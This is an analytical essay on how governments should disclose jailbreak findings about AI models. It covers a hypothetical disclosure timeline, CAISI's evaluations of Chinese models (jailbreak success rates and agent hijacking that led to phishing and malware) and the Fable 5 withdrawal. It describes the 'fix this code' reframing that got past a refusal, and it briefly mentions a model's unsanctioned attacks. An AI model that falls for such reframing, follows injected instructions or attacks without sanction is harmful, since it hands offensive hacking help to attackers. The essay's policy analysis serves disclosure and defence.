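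A report can include most of what readers need to judge a jailbreak finding, such as the model version and the state of the safeguards, without helping anyone copy the attack. Copying it requires the attack's text or a description precise enough to recreate it.

Deciding whether to reveal the general kind of technique is harder, because the information helps other developers test their own defences but also gives attackers a starting point. The body can send it to developers first and publish a broad description later, if at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar boundary for confidentiality agreements: full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential, but researchers should be able to describe their work at a high level once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

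Software researchers can be more open, because a particular attack on an ordinary flaw stops working on any computer that has the fix. A published jailbreak may remain useful after the developer has blocked it, since a small change might get it past the new safeguard or make it work on another company's model. The body should therefore not promise to release the attack text on a fixed date.

If the body withholds the attack text, outsiders have to take more on trust. The body can reduce this problem by asking the developer to confirm the result in writing, or by having another government's testers repeat the attack. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that is calculated from the text but doesn't reveal it. If someone later questions what text the testers had, the body can show it privately to a parliamentary committee, whose experts can recalculate the hash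 and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

### A hypothetical finding, from discovery to publication

In this hypothetical example, a government testing body has a 45-day disclosure deadline like CERT/CC's. It attacks Finch, a chatbot made by the invented company Larkspur, through an ordinary account with all safeguards on.

- **1 March 2027: discovery.** A tester finds a jailbreak that gets Finch to answer 46 of 50 questions on a dangerous subject.
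- **3 March: internal check.** A colleague repeats the attack from another account and gets 44 answers. The attack also works on a chatbot from a second invented company, Tamar.
- **5 March: notice.** The body writes to both companies and sends them the attack text through a secure channel. Each company receives its own results, the version tested and the planned publication date, 19 April.
- **12 March: validation.** Larkspur reproduces the attack and promises a new classifier within two weeks.
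- **26 March: fix.** Larkspur switches on the classifier.
- **30 March to 2 April: retest.** The original attack now gets one answer out of 50, but a tester who spends two days varying it gets 18. Finch also refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless questions, up from 20 before the fix.
- **6 April: draft.** Larkspur receives the draft report and has a week to correct errors and write a reply of up to 300 words.
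- **13 April: comments.** Larkspur points out a wrong version number, which the body corrects. It also asks the body to describe the jailbreak as fixed. The body declines, because variations still work.
- **19 April: publication.** The report names Finch, gives the results before and after the fix, including the extra refusals, and prints Larkspur's reply. It treats Tamar's model in the same way. It leaves out the attack text and the chatbots' answers.

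Now suppose Larkspur disputes the finding on 12 March. It accepts that the attack works but says Finch's answers are harmless because anyone could find them in a textbook. Under Anthropic's proposed severity criteria, this is an argument about capability gain. The body asks for the textbook references by 19 March. It then gives the answers and references to two outside specialists, without telling them who made the model, and asks for their judgement by 2 April.

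If the specialists find that only 9 of the 46 answers go beyond the textbooks, the body should report that number and tone down its conclusions. If they find that 40 do, the body should publish that figure on 19 April along with Larkspur's objection. It can postpone once, to 29 April, if Larkspur produces new evidence, but not merely because Larkspur still disagrees, since the company could then block the report by never agreeing.

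Larkspur might also threaten to withhold early access to its next model. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that people who report flaws to a company with a history of retaliation can bring in a neutral coordinator. A government body could ask a partner institute abroad to repeat the test, so that Larkspur would have to dispute two sets of results. The government body could also remind the company that this attack needed only an ordinary account, and that its testers could open another the day the next model went on sale.

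If someone posts the jailbreak online on 20 March, there is little reason left to wait. The body should tell both companies and publish a short warning that day, naming the affected models but not linking to the post, and hold the full report until after the retest. If the warning is wrong about Tamar's model, the body should publish the correction in the same place, just as prominently, and send it to every journalist who received the original.

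## Publishing findings about another country's models

A testing body that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to give that developer notice and a fair hearing. It has less reason to be careful with a foreign company that has never offered it early access. The testing body's government may even gain from a harsh report if the foreign company competes with domestic ones. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show how these incentives can affect which companies a government publishes findings about and what it publishes.

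### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI released its evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It also tested four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the evaluators ran downloaded weights on their own machines rather than using the vendors' hosted services. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download the other three models.

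R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

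NIST's release gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. If it is a ratio of average rates, the American rate was at most about 8% (100 ÷ 12), but it could have been much lower. The ratio would be the same if attackers hijacked the model 96% of the time and its rivals 8%, or 12% and 1%, but a business would worry more about the first case.

The release also covers matters that have little to do with security:

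- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.
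- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### Was the comparison fair?

A hosted model may have classifiers that a downloaded one lacks, which can make the two models' refusal rates seem further apart than they are. Suppose a Chinese model answers 60% of malicious requests and an American one answers 50%, but the American company's classifier blocks 90% of its model's answers. A headline could then truthfully report 60% against 5%, although the models themselves differ by only 10 percentage points.

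NIST's release doesn't say whether such classifiers protected GPT-5 and Opus 4 during the tests. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese company's model, is more open about this. Its security tests compare American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers, to Chinese models run from downloaded weights. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

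This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between an American hosted service and running a Chinese model on its own computers, if the hospital adds no protections of its own. Someone choosing between two companies' apps would need to test both apps. A researcher who wants to know which company trained its model better would need to test both models without classifiers.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights. He has an interest in the dispute because he develops open models himself, including some that don't refuse requests. He points out that the app sends users' data to China, whereas a downloaded model need not send data anywhere, and that NIST's report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. His distinction matters for privacy, but it doesn't answer the security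 findings, because an agent running on a company's own server can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

Hartford also complains that NIST didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. This is wrong as stated, because NIST included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. But the release gives no separate security figures for gpt-oss, which Hartford calls very easy to jailbreak. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the security gap reflects a difference between Chinese and American models and how much reflects a difference between open and closed ones.

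He also asks how early American models would have done. Governments had published some evidence on this. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The tests differed, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 resembled that of a leading American model less than a year earlier.

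Political narratives are harder to test fairly. CAISI counted statements that matched the Chinese Communist Party's claims, and Hartford objects that nobody tested the American models for American bias. If a model's output denies a massacre, users in any country get false information, so such a finding is useful to them. But a test that covers only one government's falsehoods can't show which models are the most politically reliable.

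### How politicians used the results

CAISI did the evaluation on political instructions, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. In his statement on the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". His department promotes American business, so it had both a commercial and a security interest in the result.

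Political control had also delayed publication. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. People who downloaded R1 in the meantime got no official warning.

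The same article argues that test results could supply the technical basis for a rule barring American companies from hosting certain Chinese models. It cites the Commerce Department's ban on products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department based that ban on Russia's legal power over the company, regardless of how well its software worked.

The Kaspersky precedent shows the difference between two arguments that critics of Chinese AI often combine. One is that Beijing can give a company orders, a danger that a low jailbreak rate won't remove. The other is that the models have weak safeguards, in which case an American model that fails the same test deserves the same restriction.

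In a joint report on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026), committee chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen also say that the models are becoming riskier as they become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour.

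Lutnick had treated DeepSeek's weak performance as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, and the chairmen treat strong performance as a reason for concern. Each view is defensible, because a poor model may be unreliable and a good one may help attackers. Together, though, they mean that no capability score would count in a Chinese developer's favour. The chairmen's point about hidden behaviour is technically reasonable, but it applies to American models too.

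Chinese commentators have noticed the pattern. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, introduces a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Huxiu's introduction says that the "security threats" in such reports ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. It was responding to the think tank rather than to CAISI, but the think tank wanted more work like CAISI's and asked the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

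### The later evaluations

CAISI's next four reports on Chinese models were more mixed than the first.

| Published | Model | Safeguards and hijacking | A result in the developer's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Not covered | Slightly outscored GPT-5 on one maths benchmark |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not covered | Cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
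| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mixed | No public hijacking attack worked |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with AISI | Safeguards didn't stop hacking tasks | Better at hacking tasks than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader |

In the first of these, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was prompted in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Just Security later wrote that CAISI had found this alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Kimi result, and it shows how advocates can drop a finding's exceptions when they repeat it.

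In its May report, CAISI checked DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro. DeepSeek had reported that the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, and the model was unlikely to have seen two of them in training.

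To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

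CAISI also reversed its earlier conclusion about cost. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive. The Commerce Department would have had little reason to publish this result if it had wanted only bad news about DeepSeek. NIST published both this evaluation and the one of Kimi K2 Thinking without a statement from the Commerce Secretary.

Of the reports after the first, the one on GLM-5.2 covered security most fully. The model refused most malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did but less often than the other Chinese ones. It resisted automated hijacking attempts for longer than other open-weight models, but not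 for as long as the closed American ones.

Anyone running GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Even if the model scores well, its refusals would do little to stop a determined attacker.

Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and had not yet reached the date it had set for releasing the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

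The testers had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their full ability. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt the attacks, but it doesn't show whether the American models' safeguards would have stopped the same attempts.

The Kimi K3 report also names the Chinese model but not the best American ones. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit-building, against an average of 76.2% for the unnamed American models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report had used the same benchmark and named the American models. Two that were publicly released, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored about 38% and 41%. Kimi K3 therefore trailed the unnamed models' average by 44 points but Opus 4.8 by only about 6. Scores from the two reports aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2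 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Still, the named comparison is more useful for judging what Kimi K3 adds to tools people can already use.

### What CAISI has published about American models

Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models, which matches the DeepSeek evaluation plus the four in the table. CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable critical report about an American model under its own name.

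The closest example is its predecessor's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report said plainly that jailbreaks usually worked, but it covered this last of four topics and added that other systems had the same weakness, that safeguards aren't a company's only protection against misuse, and that people disagree about which requests are harmful. The testers had also shared their findings with Anthropic before the model's release. NIST says they did the same with OpenAI for its o1 model, in a report that covered capabilities but not safeguards.

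NIST's release on DeepSeek has none of this context, and it doesn't mention notifying the company or receiving a reply. The figures may be accurate, but a reader of both documents would probably think that jailbreaking Claude was an example of a general problem, while jailbreaking DeepSeek was a national security problem.

In September 2025, five days before publishing its findings on DeepSeek, CAISI (2025) announced its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic but left the companies to publish the details. The American public therefore learned of ChatGPT Agent's weakness from OpenAI, and of DeepSeek's from the government.

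Both publications followed the AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to collaborate with American developers to protect them from security risks. The record could therefore be lopsided even if CAISI's staff were unbiased, because the president had given them different tasks for each country.

The results of the Gray Swan hijacking competition, which CAISI staff helped to publish, suggest that a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its security. Dziemian and colleagues included models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and none did worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

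### The case for treating foreign models differently

CAISI's defenders have a good reply to the charge of selective publication. The government does not lose access to an open-weight model by publishing a critical report on it. A private warning to the developer is also less useful than it would be for a hosted product, because the people running downloaded copies need to know about the weakness too.

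DeepSeek and Z.ai have both published capability scores, so Just Security overstates the difference when it adds that American developers test their models thoroughly and publish the results while Chinese developers do neither. But CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so the government's tests provided information that Z.ai had not.

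These reasons support publishing findings about Chinese models, but they do little to justify keeping quiet about American ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, nobody can recall it either, and CAISI had already tested it for the DeepSeek report. If open weights explained the policy, CAISI would have had the same reason to publish a separate evaluation of gpt-oss, and it could have done so without anyone's permission. It could also have attacked American hosted products through ordinary accounts and published the results once the companies had fixed the flaws.

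Protecting access better explains the lack of published findings about closed American models. That reason is practical and doesn't show that those models are safer than the ones CAISI criticised, but a buyer who sees five reports on Chinese models and none on American ones may well conclude that the American models are safer.

### Findings from other governments

American models are also foreign to Britain, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists critical or cautionary findings about several, including GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. Until 2026, AISI had the opposite imbalance to CAISI's. According to Just Security, its publications had covered only American systems, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment. AISI's agreements with American companies probably explain much of this, since they gave it models to test. A Chinese company would have had less reason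 to complain about AISI's record, because AISI scrutinised its American rivals more.

AISI has since compared the two countries' models directly. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

In December 2026 AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro against Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the same simulated networks, this time naming both. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. One extra success in so few attempts doesn't show that Kimi is better at hacking, and AISI said only that it matched Mythos. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

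The comparison was awkward for both countries. It showed that a Chinese company had released a capable hacking model that anyone could download, and that restricting Mythos had not kept the public from getting that level of ability. A government that published only what suited its own industry might have left out one of these findings.

Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service also examined a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that it distorted facts about the Baltic states. A test built around Beijing's claims about Taiwan or Tiananmen would probably have missed these distortions, so there is some value in each country testing foreign models on its own history.

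Joint testing could make such findings harder to dismiss. The United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods through an international network, and Just Security proposes regular joint assessments among close allies. A second government can catch the first one's errors, but Britain and the United States both depend on American developers for early access to models. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a result if a country without that dependence had repeated the test. Just Security suggests including India, among others, and India might serve this purpose better than another close American ally.

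### Tests of even-handedness

A reader can check whether a government has treated foreign and domestic models alike by comparing the attacks it used, the safeguards in place during testing, and how it decided whether to publish.

Testing every model with one identical jailbreak can be unfair, because one company may have trained its model to resist that particular text. CAISI used a better method for GLM-5.2. It gave testers the same pool of 31 public hijacking attacks for every model and let them choose the most effective one for each. They chose the attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the result. Testers should also spend the same effort looking for new attacks on each model.

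The best report would give two results for each model, one for the model alone and one for the product people use. If the testers can't test a closed model without its classifiers, they should say so next to the comparison. If they use one setting to show that a foreign model is weak and another to show that it is dangerous, they should explain the change.

A government body should apply the same publication rule to domestic and foreign models. Readers can test this by imagining the results with the nationalities swapped. If gpt-oss had answered 94% of malicious requests and DeepSeek 8%, would CAISI have published the finding as quickly, with the American company's name in the headline and a minister's comment above it? Readers can check the answer against the body's written policy, if it has one that sets out which models it tests, when it gives notice and when it publishes. The rule should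 also cover good results, so that a foreign developer whose model improves gets credit.

The body could also state before testing what result would reassure it. If no result would, because the real objection is to the developer's government, ministers should make that argument openly and not present it as a finding about jailbreaks.

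## When a jailbreak finding leads to a government order: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, but published neither the evidence nor the order. Three days earlier, AISI had announced progress on its own jailbreak, and some coverage treated the two findings as one.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and, at the same time, gave a small group of cyber defenders access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In the models' system card, Anthropic reported testing how often its models could turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have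 had a far better hacking tool than any Anthropic had sold to the public before.

- **9 June.** Anthropic releases both models. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, writes on X that the institute has made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.
- **11 June.** In the evening Amazon calls administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers have found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
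- **12 June.** At about 1 p.m. in Washington, the government phones Anthropic and tells it to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company receives a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. By about 10 p.m. users have lost access to Fable 5.
- **26 June.** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- **30 June.** The government lifts the controls.
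- **1 July.** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

The directive covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days, and it then stayed offline for more than two weeks.

### Two findings about one model

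AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the system card reproduces its conclusions. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still modifying the attack when the model went on sale.

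AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing period. It had also needed to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so it warned readers not to use the hours it had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. One such comparison would be with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model within six hours in April.

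Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged AISI's progress and cited a bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that participants spent roughly that much time attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A separate private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak, but participants couldn't automate attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. AISI's shorter test was therefore important evidence about Fable 5.

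The Amazon report described a much simpler procedure. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic gave her a copy, and Willison (2026) quotes her description. The researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then changed the request to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

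A script that tests a patch often has to try to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker may be able to use it as a starting point. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

| | AISI's finding | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| How it was shared | With Anthropic, then with the public on launch day | Privately with US officials, two days after launch |
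| Method | A jailbreak developed for the test and kept private | Asking the model to fix code it had refused to review |
| What the testers got | Answers to offensive questions and, sometimes, several malicious steps by an agent | Vulnerabilities in the test code, and a demonstration of how to exploit one |
| Main limit | Complete long tasks did not work reliably | Weaker models could do the same, according to Anthropic |

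SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) conflated the two findings. It linked the order to Davies's post but called the connection unclear, and it also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. It later described Anthropic as dismissing "the flaw discovered by the U.K. team", but Anthropic had been responding to a report about asking the model to fix a codebase.

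Anthropic was not very clear about AISI's finding either. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said nobody had shown the company even a narrow jailbreak of concern that led to a harmful result. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. Both statements are hard to reconcile with AISI's report of malicious actions by an agent, unless Anthropic meant that weaker models could do the same. AISI's published summary doesn't include the model's answers, so readers can't check this.

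**Did AISI's post contribute to the order?** Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* both identify Amazon's report as the trigger. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, which could also describe AISI. But Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report in which a person close to the White House said Amazon had flagged it.

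The timing also suggests that Amazon prompted the order. AISI's post had been public for two days without any reported move against the model, and the government acted within a day of Amazon's call. The post may have made officials more willing to believe Amazon, but no public evidence shows that they relied on it or that AISI asked them to act.

Less is known about the other callers. Axios reports that at least five more companies contacted senior officials that Thursday and Friday. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies may have found their own jailbreaks or may have been passing on concern about Amazon's.

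### How dangerous was the "fix this code" technique?

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique did not give users any new capability. The company found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

The company also said that the technique had only unblocked requests in a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. If the librarians forbid their chatbot to discuss the last three chapters of any detective novel, a reader who gets it to describe the weather in the final chapter has broken the rule without learning who committed the crime. Fable 5's margin was wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model, so a jailbreak could unblock more harmless requests.

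The administration was more worried about the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level of capability Mythos had set.

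The two sides could have settled much of this by trying the technique on harder code. The flaws in the Amazon report were evidently easy enough for weaker models to find, so Anthropic's comparison shows that those answers gave an attacker little help. It doesn't show what would have happened if someone had asked Fable 5 to "fix" a well-defended program with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but a test on easy code was unlikely to expose one.

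The system card contains some indirect evidence. In a test that involved exploiting the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so they would probably have caught most undisguised attempts to build a serious attack. However, they flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, by which time the model had often done a good deal of work, and the test didn't disguise the attack as a repair.

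Officials could reasonably have wanted an answer before leaving the model on sale. But the outputs Amazon did obtain can't justify the order by themselves, because GPT-5.5 could produce them without a jailbreak and stayed on the market.

CAISI might have been able to settle the question. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of this judgement appears to be public, not the tests behind it. If the account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, acted against the model.

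CAISI may have reached that view only after the order. *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a newsletter post by thezvi that gathers the early reporting, quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He noticed that the reporting all pointed to senior White House officials, and that none of it suggested experts from CAISI or the National Security Agency had taken part in the decision.

### Two accounts of 12 June

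Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the flaw. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them. The official also said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

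People close to Anthropic deny that anyone begged. They say the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. The company says it received only verbal evidence and that the directive contained no specific details of the national security concern.

The accounts differ mainly over whether officials gave Amodei enough detail to act on. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models offline that day and that Anthropic hadn't removed them when the directive arrived. The 90 minutes would have ended at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the directive, so there was time for both an ultimatum and long, tense calls. Amodei took part in three of the calls and asked for more time and information.

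Officials also told Politico that they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a journalist reporting at its headquarters that day also denied it. A person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request.

The administration's reasons went beyond the jailbreak. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

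In a later Axios story, which thezvi quotes, officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. They probably meant the 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, what appears to be the same order set up a voluntary framework for AI companies. The White House didn't finalise its framework for testing frontier models until August.

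If testing was voluntary, it is unclear what obligation Anthropic had broken. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic also says the US government helped red-team the safeguards before launch. Officials may have expected more deference than the order required, but a company can't easily comply with an unwritten expectation.

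The 2 June order also provided for a clearinghouse where federal agencies would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. It might eventually be a sensible place to send a report like Amazon's. In June, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent and other officials.

### An export order that nobody could read

The government had no obvious way to force a model off the market under the voluntary framework, so it used export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for an activity that the department finds may involve the development of weapons of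 mass destruction.

Commerce has often sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, telling them to get a licence before selling to particular Chinese customers. It does not publish the letters, which take effect quickly and sometimes come before a public rule.

The Fable 5 directive was far broader because it applied to every foreign national in the world. CNAS says the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain how the directive applied in Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised other companies to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

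The Fable 5 letter affected everyone who used the model, whereas a secret letter to a chip exporter affects one seller and a few buyers, who can usually work out what the government wants. Other developers needed to know whether a narrow jailbreak could now get their own products taken off the market, and customers needed to know whether the model had been unsafe. Without seeing the letter, lawyers can't tell how Commerce connected a hacking jailbreak with weapons of mass destruction, or whether it relied on some other power.

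Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models had the same weakness. That would have let outsiders check the order against its stated purpose without seeing the jailbreak. It would also have addressed the suspicion that officials had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were in court. Sacks denied any connection, but because the order was unpublished, readers had little evidence beyond his denial.

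Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report. Anthropic gave it to her to appraise and was not paying her, according to *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, and that the model had worked as intended. Her description is specific and nobody has publicly contradicted its details, but the company under investigation chose her to assess the evidence. The government could have answered her by publishing the report or choosing its own expert.

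### Reasons for keeping the evidence secret

The government still had reasonable grounds for saying little at first. Anyone can copy a request as short as "fix this code", and Anthropic had no specific defence against it on 12 June. If the technique did work on harder programs, announcing it while the model was on sale would have shown criminals how to use it.

Companies may also report problems more readily in confidence. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had a lot to lose from a public accusation. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. If part of the concern was a China-linked group's access to Mythos, publishing the evidence might have shown that group how American agencies had noticed it.

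These reasons weakened within days. Nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 once Anthropic had shut the models down, and the press had already named Amazon. Moussouris published the wording of the request around 16 June. After that, secrecy mainly protected any intelligence the government had about China, which it could have left out of a statement about the jailbreak.

None of these reasons justifies keeping the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the company would have received the details privately. Anthropic says that on 12 June it received a deadline without the details and had to look for them itself.

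CNAS proposed a procedure that would separate these decisions. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks and variants of them, and try them on other companies' models. They would then judge the severity of each attack and authorise disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. The government's response could range from a patch, to restricting access to verified users, to ending public access. In June, within a day of Amazon's call, officials demanded an end to public access.

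### Consequences abroad and at home

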